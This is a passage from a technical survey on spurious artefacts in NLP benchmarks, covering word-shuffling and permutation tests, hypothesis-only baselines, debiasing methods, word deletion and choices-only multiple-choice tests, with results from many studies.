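The hypothesis alone contains 0.57 bits, most of which probably come from artefacts, and shuffled pairs contain about 0.54 bits more. The premise alone has no usable information, so the extra bits must come from comparing the words of the two sentences. A model could make that comparison by counting shared words, which is a shortcut. It could also relate "sleeping" in the premise to "running" in the hypothesis, which is much closer to the task. The overlap view contains only 0.30 bits, some of which may duplicate information in the hypothesis, so counting shared words probably doesn't account for all of the extra bits.

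Artefacts can be hard to separate from evidence, as a hate speech dataset shows. Its posts are labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither", and they contain 0.724 bits of BERT-usable information about the label. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained, about two thirds of the total. A slur is often good evidence that a post is hateful. But the list also includes variants of slurs that some Black Americans use among themselves, and these words predict the label "offensive" even where their use is harmless. The measure can't show how much of the 0.490 bits comes from each kind of word.

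In a related experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on shuffled examples and tested it on intact ones. On MNLI it reached about 97% of the accuracy of a model trained on intact text. On SST-2, where the task is to decide whether a comment from a film review is positive or negative, it scored 92.0%, compared with 94.0% for the model trained on intact text. A model can therefore score well on either dataset without learning much about word order from that dataset, though RoBERTa could already have learned about word order in pretraining, which used ordinary text.

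### Permutation tests on trained models

Sinha and colleagues ran the largest permutation test on NLI. They trained models on intact MNLI pairs and then made 100 shuffled versions of each test pair, moving every word in both sentences out of its original position. They left out pairs with sentences too short to produce enough versions.

Sinha and colleagues' best-known figure is that RoBERTa-large gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of MNLI pairs, although its ordinary accuracy was 90.6%. We learn very little from this, because a model that guessed at random would score even higher: in 100 attempts, it would give the correct label at least once for practically every pair. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the figure approaches 100% as the number of versions grows.

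Their other measures are more useful. When RoBERTa got the intact pair right, it also got 70.7% of the shuffled versions right. When it got the intact pair wrong but at least one shuffled version right, it got 38.3% of the shuffled versions right. These figures imply an accuracy of about 67% on shuffled MNLI, which is halfway between guessing and its accuracy on intact pairs, or slightly better. On SNLI, the same calculation gives about 72%, compared with 87.9% on intact pairs.

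That 16-point drop on SNLI is larger than a 6% loss of usable information would suggest. The comparison is rough because the models and units differ, but some of the drop probably comes from the distribution shift. A permutation test can therefore underestimate how much information about the answer the words contain.

The older networks in the comparison behaved more like models that ignore word order completely. For the pairs it got right intact, InferSent, a recurrent network from 2017, also got 84.2% of the shuffled versions right. The result also held in Chinese, where RoBERTa's share was 72.6%, but RoBERTa's share on the first round of ANLI was only 39.2%.

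Gupta and colleagues measured how often pretrained models kept their original predictions on corrupted MNLI pairs. Averaged over all corruptions, the rate was 67.1% for BERT-base and 69.0% for BERT-large, and 71.7% for RoBERTa-base and 73.5% for RoBERTa-large, so the larger models were slightly less sensitive to the corruptions. Standard methods for correcting overconfidence hardly changed the results, lowering the rate on reordered text from 82.4% to between 80.4% and 81.9%.

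Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, extended the test to six two-label tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tasks. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on each task and selected equal numbers of correctly classified examples for each label. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example, or swapped two of its nouns. Accuracy was therefore 100% before these edits, and guessing would give 50%.

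| Task | What the model decides | Words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| RTE | Whether a premise entails a hypothesis | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | Whether a review comment is positive | 84.0 | 97.8 |
| QNLI | Whether a text answers a question | 89.4 | 94.3 |

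CoLA is the only task where shuffling reduced the models to chance. These models had the same pretraining as those for the other tasks, so they could use word order when the training data required it.

Pham and colleagues also looked for the cues the models used instead. For SST-2, they estimated which word contributed most to each prediction and looked it up in a dictionary of positive and negative words. Every comment whose top word was positive had a positive label, and 94.4% of those whose top word was negative had a negative label. They calculated that this one word would give the right answer for at least 60% of the examples.

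For QNLI, the important cue was words shared by the question and the text. RoBERTa-base has 144 attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Pham and colleagues identified 15 that matched similar words regardless of position. Disabling those 15 lowered accuracy on the selected examples from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%.

### Shuffled HANS

HANS is a useful test because the two sentences in each pair share nearly all their words, and the label usually depends on the order of those words. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) tested RoBERTa-large models on shuffled HANS. The models labeled each pair by filling a blank between the premise and the hypothesis with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Each model was trained on only 16 examples per label. The table averages the results for the three HANS rules.

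| Training data | HANS pairs | Intact | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Entailment | 98.7 | 90.6 |
| MNLI | Not entailment | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| SNLI | Entailment | 91.3 | 80.6 |
| SNLI | Not entailment | 31.7 | 20.4 |

The MNLI model answered "entailment" for about nine in ten shuffled pairs, whatever the correct label. Its high accuracy on the entailment half was therefore not evidence that it understood the shuffled text. Its overall accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Shuffling had removed the task signal and kept the overlap shortcut, as a biased view should.

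Kavumba and colleagues conclude that these models hardly rely on the meaning of the input. The MNLI model's results fit that conclusion, since its overall accuracy was only 53% on intact pairs. The SNLI model's results are less clear. On the pairs that target plain word overlap, it got 57.0% of the non-entailments right when they were intact and 16.7% when they were shuffled, so it did use word order there. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because the standard deviation between the three runs was 17.8 points in the intact condition.

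### Artefacts or fair evidence

Gupta and colleagues take it as a sign that models have learned spurious correlations when they stay accurate on shuffled text. Kavumba and colleagues make a similar inference about COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect in which each question gives an event and two possible causes or effects. RoBERTa chose correctly 78% of the time after they shuffled the words of the answers, so they concluded that the questions contain superficial cues.

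Correct answers on shuffled text do not prove that a model is using a shortcut. For example, one COPA question asks whether the liquid in a bottle froze or poured out after "I tipped the bottle". A reader can answer this without the word order by knowing that tipping a bottle makes liquid pour out, and COPA is supposed to test that kind of knowledge.

A reader can also restore much of the order. The words of the bamboo premise make two sensible sentences:

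- A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock.
- Two men selling bamboo sticks talking to a woman on a loading dock.

Both sentences entail that there are at least three people on the dock, so the lost information doesn't matter for that hypothesis. It does matter who is selling for the hypothesis that a woman is not taking money for any of her sticks, because only the first sentence supports the label "contradiction". Yet the shuffled hypothesis contains "woman", "her" and "sticks", which suggests that the woman is the seller. A reader using these clues would probably choose the right label, though with less confidence than someone with the original sentences.

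Sinha and colleagues found some evidence that models do something like this. The transformer models still gave the correct label to 66% of the shuffled pairs that kept the fewest of their original neighbouring words, so keeping those neighbours explained only part of the results. The researchers also checked whether each word's new neighbours were the parts of speech that usually surround it in the training data. The transformers gave the correct label more often when the neighbours were more typical, but the older networks did not show this pattern. This is a correlation, but it suggests that transformers partly reconstruct the grammar from what they have learned about individual words.

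How well people do on the same task should help settle the dispute, but the existing experiments are small and hard to interpret. Sinha and colleagues gave 200 shuffled MNLI pairs to two experts in NLI. One labelled 58.1% correctly, well above the 33% expected from guessing, and the other 37.8%, which is consistent with guessing. The researchers had selected only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly when shuffled, so the experts could not have beaten it. On the half that RoBERTa also labelled correctly in their original word order, the better expert reached 64.9%.

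Gupta and colleagues asked crowdworkers to try to reconstruct corrupted NLI examples and label them. The workers gave the correct label for 35% of these examples and 77% of intact ones. But only 50 of the 450 corrupted examples were randomly shuffled. Others had lost half their words, and some had a completely different hypothesis, so their original label may not have been correct. The 35% is therefore weak evidence about shuffling.

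Pham and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people can tolerate unusual word order. In one, Francis Mollica and colleagues (2020) found that scrambled sentences activated the brain's language areas as strongly as intact ones, provided that closely related words stayed near each other. Full shuffling doesn't meet that condition. People and models may also share a weakness, since people sometimes interpret a sentence with an implausible meaning as if its words were in a more plausible order.

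In the retraining results, restoring the order of SNLI's words adds only about 0.07 bits, which suggests that SNLI contains few pairs in which order decides the label and nothing else reveals it. This is a limitation of the dataset, because training on it does little to teach models who did what to whom, but it doesn't make the other 1.11 bits an artefact.

### Undecided training on shuffled text

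Training a model to be undecided on shuffled text, as FairFlow's shuffle branch does, rightly discourages it from relying on artefacts if the words reveal the label only through them. If the words are also legitimate evidence, this training penalises the model for using, for example, the fact that tipping a bottle makes liquid pour out.

Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, tried to make a model avoid word-only features without showing it any shuffled text. They trained a main network together with a small network that ignores word order, and removed from the combined output whatever the small network's output could account for. The main network's accuracy on MNLI fell from 69.8% to 68.4%. Its accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.3% on non-contradiction pairs that contained words typical of contradictions, and from 59.4% to 69.3% on non-entailment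 pairs with high word overlap.

These are sizeable gains for a small drop in performance, though they were measured on recurrent networks much weaker than BERT. The small drop also suggests that the method removed only part of the information in the words. Zhou and Bansal concede that some word-level patterns are part of the task, since a hypothesis that shares most of its words with the premise is in fact more likely to be entailed by it.

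Training a model to be undecided on shuffled text could also leave the shortcut in place, if the model learns to recognise shuffled text and is undecided only on that text. Shuffled text is easy to recognise. Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect sentences in which they had swapped just two words, and it was about 95% accurate.

Sinha and colleagues' results are consistent with this outcome. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI with an added term that rewarded high entropy on one shuffled version of each pair. The shuffled text went through the main classifier, so the high entropy could not be confined to a separate head, as it might be in FairFlow. After training, the share of MNLI pairs for which the model labelled at least one of 100 shuffled versions correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. A model whose answers varied at all would be right about nearly every pair at least once in 100 attempts.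 A share so close to one third therefore means the model gave almost every shuffled text the same label, presumably because it assigned that label a very slightly higher probability than the others.

The model's accuracy on intact text barely changed, rising from 90.5% to 90.8% on MNLI and from 88.2% to 88.8% on SNLI's test set. On the three rounds of ANLI, it went from 45.6% to 47.0%, from 27.1% to 25.8% and from 26.8% to 24.3%, a small loss on average. The training clearly changed how the model treated shuffled text, but there is no sign that it made the model more robust on real sentences. Sinha and colleagues did not report a test on HANS, which might have shown an improvement that these datasets miss.

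Gupta and colleagues compared three remedies on RoBERTa-base. The first treats an input as invalid if the model's confidence is below a threshold. The second also uses a threshold, but first trains the model to make high-entropy predictions on corrupted text. The third adds "invalid" as an extra label. The table gives the results for MNLI, with corrupted text from all nine of their methods.

| Method | Accuracy on intact pairs | Corrupted pairs recognised |
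|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.3 | – |
| Threshold only | 83.4 | 58.0 |
| High entropy and threshold | 86.1 | 89.2 |
| Extra "invalid" label | 85.4 | 97.1 |

They describe the remedies as causing no drop in performance, but on MNLI performance fell 1.2 points even with the best one. The extra label did less harm on SNLI, where accuracy stayed at 90.9%. Forced Invalidation also trains models to label shuffled text as invalid. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports that the trained models rejected most shuffled inputs with high confidence. This result is useful for a system that might receive garbled input, but it doesn't show how the models interpret intact text.

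Pham and colleagues tested sensitivity to word order more directly. They fine-tuned the RoBERTa models that had learned to detect swapped words on the GLUE tasks in the ordinary way. On shuffled examples, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 64.0% for RTE and from 91.1% to 82.4% for QNLI, so the models had become more sensitive to order. On intact text, the average change was between −0.3 and +1.0 points, with the largest gain on RTE, which depends most on word order of the five tasks they tried. A model can therefore lose much of its accuracy on shuffled text without becoming much better or worse at the task.

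### Scrambled text and current models

The permutation tests on NLI used models from 2017 to 2020. Researchers have more recently studied other questions about scrambled text, and their results depend heavily on what is scrambled and what the model has to produce.

Scrambling the letters within words is now a minor obstacle for large models. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), GPT-4 had a recovery rate of 96% when restoring text in which every word's letters were scrambled, compared with 73% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for the open model Falcon-180B. But this kind of scrambling keeps the words in order, so each word's neighbours help to identify it. In *Word Form Matters* (2025), language models recovered the meaning of such words gradually across layers and attended more to the letters themselves as the scrambling got worse.

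Predicting missing words, by contrast, depends strongly on order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) reports that shuffling whole sentences lowered the accuracy of two multilingual models on this task almost to zero in every language tested. The paper notes that shuffling also makes the text ill-formed, so the result includes the effect of unfamiliar input. Still, the contrast with NLI suggests that classification is unusually tolerant of shuffling because a rough idea of the content is often enough.

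A model's ability to put the words back in order matters more for biased views. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-2 models pretrained only on scrambled English. They fine-tuned the models on 100,000 pairs of scrambled and original sentences from transcribed speech. The sentences averaged about 13 tokens, roughly the length of the bamboo premise. The model for fully shuffled text restored about 23% of new sentences exactly and recovered about half of the grammatical relations, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. The shuffled sentences preserved 18% of these relations by chance.

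On sentences from books, which averaged more than 40 tokens, the same method almost never restored the original. The output was fluent but had a different meaning. Shuffling is therefore likely to remove more of the meaning from long premises than from short hypotheses.

An exact match is a severe test, because many shuffled sentences have more than one sensible order. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, avoided this ambiguity by using 3,543 fixed four-character expressions from Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with one accepted order. They gave twelve language models every possible wrong order. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models restored between 12% and 31% of the expressions, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 20% to 62%, but most models gained much less. The models often gave a reasonable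 explanation of an expression even when they failed to restore its order. A model can therefore access the meaning without fully recovering the order, which fits the fair-evidence explanation of the NLI results. But these expressions have little grammar to reconstruct, so restoring them depends partly on having memorised them.

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected the reasoning that models wrote before answering mathematics problems from AIME 2025, science questions from GPQA-Diamond and programming problems from CodeElo. They then put all the words in random order, returned the shuffled reasoning to the model that wrote it and made the model answer immediately. Each cell below gives accuracy with intact reasoning, shuffled reasoning and no reasoning.

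| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 / 77.7 / 0.0 | 58.1 / 48.0 / 35.9 | 55.9 / 0.3 / 7.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 / 62.2 / 4.0 | 71.2 / 55.6 / 44.4 | 50.3 / 31.1 / 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 / 89.7 / 0.0 | 78.8 / 69.7 / 47.0 | 63.5 / 27.2 / 0.0 |

Two of the three models lost no accuracy on mathematics when the words of the reasoning were shuffled. Replacing the words with random ones from the same reasoning left accuracy below 4%, so keeping the full set of words mattered. But every AIME answer is a whole number, and the reasoning usually states it. When Chen and colleagues masked all the digits, accuracy fell to zero. The models were finding an answer among the shuffled words rather than following the argument. They were doing more than picking the most frequent candidate, because adding false answers three times as often as the true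 one did not lower accuracy.

Shuffling did far more damage in programming, where the answer is itself an ordered text. This resembles the GLUE results, where shuffling preserved accuracy when a few words revealed the answer but eliminated it when the task was about word order.

None of these recent experiments shuffled NLI pairs, and the largest models in them date from 2025, so they don't show how much of SNLI's or MNLI's task signal a current model could recover. The definition of usable information gives a reason to expect a current model to recover more than BERT. If one family of models contains another, the larger family can extract at least as much information from any text. Newer models don't contain BERT, but one that is better at restoring word order could get more meaning from the same shuffled sentences. As a result, shuffling that leaves BERT with mostly shortcuts might still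 leave a stronger model with much of the task signal.

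## Dropping part of the input

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis of each NLI pair gets about 70% of SNLI and 60% of MNLI right, so the hypotheses contain a lot of information about the labels. This doesn't show that a model given both sentences ignores the premise, and a dataset on which such a classifier fails may still contain artefacts.

Deleting random words has a less predictable effect than deleting a whole sentence, because at the usual rate of 50% it is as likely to remove a one-word shortcut as to keep it. Dropping the question from a multiple-choice item is also a problem with large language models, which can sometimes work out the question from the answer choices alone.

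### Hypothesis-only classifiers

Two groups published hypothesis-only results on SNLI and MNLI in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak and colleagues gave only the hypothesis to InferSent, a recurrent network that normally encodes both sentences. Both groups trained a new classifier on hypotheses and their labels, then tested it on other hypotheses.

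Stronger networks later scored higher on the same sentences. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019), BERT reached 70.1% on SNLI. On MNLI, Liu and colleagues got 60.4% with RoBERTa-base, and *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) reports 61.7% with a large version of T5.

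| Hypothesis-only classifier | Year | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | – | 34.3 | 35.2 |
| fastText | 2018 | 67.0 | 52.3 |
| InferSent | 2018 | 69.0 | 55.2 |
| BERT | 2019 | 70.1 | – |
| RoBERTa-base | 2020 | – | 60.4 |
| T5-v1.1-large | 2023 | – | 61.7 |

The MNLI figures come from its "mismatched" evaluation set, whose genres do not occur in the training data, except possibly the T5 figure, for which Elazar and colleagues do not specify the set. A hypothesis-only score is a lower limit on how well the label can be predicted from the hypothesis, since a better classifier may score higher. The hypothesis alone gives BERT nearly half of the usable information it can extract from SNLI.

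Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and their classifier beat the most common label on six. It gained most on SNLI and MNLI, where crowdworkers had written the hypotheses. Its success had different causes in different datasets:

- In SNLI, single words gave the label away. "Nobody" occurred 52 times in their count, always in contradictions. "Sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps" were also strong signs of contradiction, probably because most of the photo captions used as premises describe an activity, and a sleeping person isn't doing it.
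- In FN+, a program had made the hypotheses by replacing words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements left ungrammatical sentences. Of 50 hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled "entailed", 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the 50 it correctly labelled "not entailed".
- In SPR, the hypotheses describe properties of people and things, such as "Experts were sentient". The classifier scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result with both sentences, 80.6%. It had learned which kinds of things are sentient.

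The last case is not a shortcut in the usual sense, because experts are sentient in any dataset. Poliak and colleagues call it a different category of bias and say it is "not strictly wrong" from the perspective of language understanding. Still, it means many SPR examples don't test whether a model can relate two sentences.

The length of an SNLI hypothesis, like its word choice, is a cue to its label. Gururangan and colleagues found that about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Writers of neutral hypotheses add details, and writers of entailments often just remove words from the premise.

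### Do models with both sentences use the cue?

A hypothesis-only classifier has to use whatever cues the hypothesis contains, while a model that also sees the premise could learn to compare the two sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if the relevant context is hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly when given all the information.

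Deleting the premise from a trained model's input does not establish whether the model relies on the premise because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, the unfamiliar input may itself affect the answer. A better test still gives the model two sentences but changes one of them.

Tan and colleagues ran an early version of this test by randomly swapping premises between SNLI test pairs. A model that relied only on the relation between the sentences should then match the old labels about a third of the time. A recurrent network that encoded each sentence separately matched them 50% of the time, down from 70% with the correct premises. ESIM, a stronger network that compares the sentences word by word, fell from 88% to 40.5%. Both models relied partly on the hypothesis alone, but ESIM did so much less.

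Srikanth and Rudinger chose SNLI pairs that either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa-base or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, so the pairs were likely to contain artefacts. They then edited each premise by hand so that a different label became correct. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which a girl walks an ox in a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which entails the same hypothesis. The table shows how often a RoBERTa-base model trained on both premises and hypotheses gave the new label, with 50 pairs for each kind of change.

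| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, so the model used the premise. A word-counting model that saw both sentences scored 16%. RoBERTa also got about 75% right on 300 edited examples from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

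The paper's title still overstates the result. The same RoBERTa model scored 91% on ordinary SNLI pairs, about 18 points higher than on pairs whose hypothesis pointed to the wrong label. Accuracy was 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment, although Srikanth and Rudinger describe it as consistently above 70%. One possible reason is that neutral hypotheses tend to contain added details, and the model kept treating such a detail as a sign of "neutral" even after the premise confirmed it.

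Elazar and colleagues automated the test and applied it to more models. They took pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with one from another pair. The sentences should now be unrelated, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. They checked 50 of the new MNLI pairs by hand, and the original label was no longer correct for any of them. They left out SNLI because its captions are so similar that "neutral" was the right label for only 70% of the new pairs.

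On MNLI, twelve fine-tuned models changed their answers between 46.9% and 81.8% of the time. BERT-base changed its answer on 74.6% of the pairs and BERT-large on 64.3%. In five of the six model families, the larger model changed its answer less often than the smaller one. On RTE, a smaller NLI dataset whose hypotheses reveal much less about the answer, every model that had learned the task changed its answer at least 97% of the time.

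However, models do not always ignore the rest of the input when one part contains a strong cue. On the reading test SQuAD 2.0, a question-only model scored 98.5%, yet models given both the question and the passage reacted to a swapped input at least 97.6% of the time. Partial-input accuracy was a poor guide to how the full-input models behaved.

GPT-3, which was prompted with examples instead of fine-tuned, became less sensitive to changes in the input when given more examples. It changed its answer for 92.9% of MNLI pairs with no examples and for 62.0% with three per label, although the examples improved its ordinary accuracy.

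Training on randomly paired sentences labeled "neutral" raised T5-large's attentiveness on MNLI from 71.5% to 99.7% and left its accuracy at 89.3%. But Elazar and colleagues warn that a model can pass their test by counting shared words, because randomly paired sentences share few. Such a model would still fail HANS.

The same distinction between whether a cue exists and whether a model uses it matters outside NLI. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies models that judge which step caused an AI agent to fail. It moves one cue within the record of the agent's work and leaves the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

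### A shortcut that needs both sentences

A low hypothesis-only score shows that one classifier could not predict the label well from the hypothesis alone. It does not measure patterns that appear only when the premise and hypothesis are together.

Suppose an NLI dataset has two labels, and half of its premises and half of its hypotheses end with a full stop. Workers write entailments by trimming a copy of the premise, keeping its ending. For the other label, they write the hypothesis from scratch, and in this invented dataset it always ends with a full stop if the premise doesn't, and without one if the premise does. The four combinations below are equally common.

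| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Full stop | Entailment |
| No full stop | No full stop | Entailment |
| Full stop | No full stop | Not entailment |
| No full stop | Full stop | Not entailment |

Half of the hypotheses with a full stop are entailments, and so are half of those without one. The same is true of the premises. A classifier that relies on punctuation can therefore only guess when it sees one sentence, but it labels every pair correctly when it sees both. Each sentence's punctuation alone provides 0 bits of information about the label, and the two together provide 1 bit.

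Puli and colleagues used this exclusive-or pattern to show that masking can work perfectly. In their example the exclusive-or was the task signal, so masking one part removed exactly what it should. Masking removes the exclusive-or just as completely here, where it is the shortcut.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber built a version for SNLI's three labels. They added one of three code words (A, C or E) to each premise and another (B, D or F) to each hypothesis:

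| Label | Code words that indicate it |
|---|---|
| Entailment | A+B, C+D, E+F |
| Contradiction | A+F, C+B, E+D |
| Neutral | A+D, C+F, E+B |

Every code word occurs once with each label, so no code word predicts the label on its own. A model given both sentences can look up the label from the pair of code words, without using the meaning of either sentence.

They also looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. When they gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The hypothesis-only model had failed on 29.9% of the pairs, so the 4.5-point gain amounts to 15% of these "hard" pairs. BERT with both complete sentences scored 88.3%.

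In one of these pairs, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The label is "contradiction" because the boy in the premise is smiling at the camera. Feng and colleagues count the pattern as an artefact because they consider the extra word useless to a person. That seems too strict, since people often smile for cameras and the word is therefore at least weak evidence about the scene. In another of their examples, the extra word is "train" and the hypothesis says that a boy is playing with toys. The connection is fairly direct because the premise is about a toy train. Some of the 15% probably comes from real but weak task signal.

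Word overlap is a clearer case of a shortcut that needs both sentences, so no hypothesis-only test can detect it. The problem also affects datasets built to resist such tests. SWAG, a set of questions about how a situation continues, uses wrong answers that fooled several partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT soon solved the dataset easily with the full input. Feng and colleagues conclude that such filtering may make a dataset just hard enough to fool the filters.

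### Deleting random words

The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) puts masking, dropping and shuffling words in the same group as hypothesis-only tests. But deleting the premise has the same effect on every pair, while deleting random words may remove a shortcut from one pair and leave it in another.

Suppose each token disappears independently with probability d. If k words each give the label away, at least one survives with probability 1 − dᵏ. If the evidence requires k words together, it survives with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. With d = 0.5:

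| Number of words, k | At least one survives | All survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 6.3% |

If each token is dropped independently with probability one half, a single "not" remains half the time. The hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping alone" contains three words that Poliak and colleagues found to be typical of contradictions, and at least one of them remains 87.5% of the time. If the operator instead removes exactly half the tokens, as Cheng and Amiri describe, the chance depends slightly on sentence length. With three such words among ten tokens, it is 91.7%.

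The last column shows the best argument for random deletion, which is that it destroys evidence spread over several words more often than it destroys single-word cues. Comparing "sleeping" in one sentence with "running" in the other requires both words, and working out who did what to whom requires several. But some task signal is a single word and some shortcuts need several, so deletion does not separate shortcuts from the task signal. Word overlap, for example, is a shortcut that needs several words. When a hypothesis consists entirely of words from the premise, each word that remains has only an even chance that its match in the premise remains too.

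Losing the cue half the time also weakens the correction a biased model provides. In the earlier example, 7% of hypotheses contain a negation word, and of those, 80% are contradictions and 10% are entailments. Suppose the biased model uses only this word, and each example's weight is one minus the probability the biased model assigns to the correct label, as in Clark and colleagues' reweighting.

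| Pair with a negation word | Weight if the word survives | Weight if it disappears | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Entailment | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

When the word is always present, an entailment that goes against the shortcut counts 4.5 times as much as a contradiction that follows it. Random deletion reduces this ratio to about 1.8. A lower deletion rate would preserve more of the correction, but also more of the task. At a 20% rate, "not" survives 80% of the time and a comparison between two words survives 64% of the time.

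### Deleting chosen words

Researchers can also choose which words to delete. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Shi Feng and colleagues introduced input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word that matters least to the model's prediction and stops when any further removal would change that prediction. For SNLI, they shortened only the hypothesis.

The procedure often left one or two words. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the original hypothesis says that two men are dancing. The model still predicted "contradiction" when the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", which the premise supports. People generally could not justify the model's answers from the remaining words, but the model's confidence stayed high.

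This is better evidence of misplaced confidence than of a particular shortcut, and it doesn't show that "dancing" is an artefact of SNLI. The procedure searches for the fragment that preserves the prediction, so it finds unusual cases by design, and the model had never learned how to handle fragments. Feng and colleagues treated the result as a problem of confidence and trained the models to give high-entropy predictions on the reduced inputs, an early form of undecided training. The models then needed more words to keep their predictions, and their accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. As with shuffled text, this doesn't show whether the models relied less on shortcuts in complete sentences.

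In *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021), Aarne Talman and colleagues removed whole word classes, such as all nouns or all verbs, from the training data, the test data or both. Many of the resulting sentence pairs made no sense, yet accuracy on MNLI often stayed high, which they took as a sign of artefacts. As with shuffling, the result is more informative about the dataset when the same word class is missing from both the training and test data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis later applied the same approach to large language models.

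Deleting a whole word class, unlike deleting words at random, always removes the same words. Removing the nouns always keeps "not" and deletes "cat", another word typical of contradictions in SNLI. But word classes don't separate shortcuts from task signal either. Without its nouns, the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" becomes "A is not taking for any of her". The negation remains, but so does "taking", which a model could reasonably compare with "selling" in the premise.

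### Multiple-choice questions without the question

The partial-input test for multiple-choice benchmarks hides the question and shows only the choices. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this with four language models on ARC (science questions), MMLU (academic questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a situation continues). The models did better than always picking the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases. LLaMA-2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, where each question has four choices.

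These models had seen at most 25 examples from the benchmark in their prompts, whereas a hypothesis-only classifier learns from hundreds of thousands. They had little chance to learn the habits of the dataset's writers, so they must have relied mainly on what they already knew. The exception may be HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, because a language model could recognise the difference in style.

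Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations:

1. **Memorisation.** They showed the question but made the choices useless, by leaving them blank or listing the correct answer four times. A model that remembered the answer's letter could still give it. Accuracy hardly ever exceeded that of the most common answer.
2. **Judging each choice alone.** They asked whether each choice was correct without showing the others. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than seeing all four, so the models were comparing the choices.
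3. **Guessing the question.** They asked the model to write a question that fitted the choices and then to answer it. This gave about the same accuracy as the ordinary choices-only test on ARC and MMLU.

Among 43 ARC cases in which LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and then chosen the correct answer, its question had the same meaning as the original in 42%. None of the questions used the original wording, which counts somewhat against memorisation.

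When a model sees only the answer choices, it may guess the question from them, which makes the result hard to interpret. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of choices made up of Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might notice that the other items are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling and pick the can for that reason. The second method uses the knowledge the question was meant to test.

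Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, studied the reasoning that newer models write before answering. They tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. GPT-5 got 55.7% of ARC right from the answer choices alone. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing. Giving GPT-5 Mini more time to reason barely raised its choices-only score.

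They then classified the strategies in 180 written explanations for ARC. Some were plainly superficial, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for what the choices had in common or guessed the question. The guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered incorrectly. For MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

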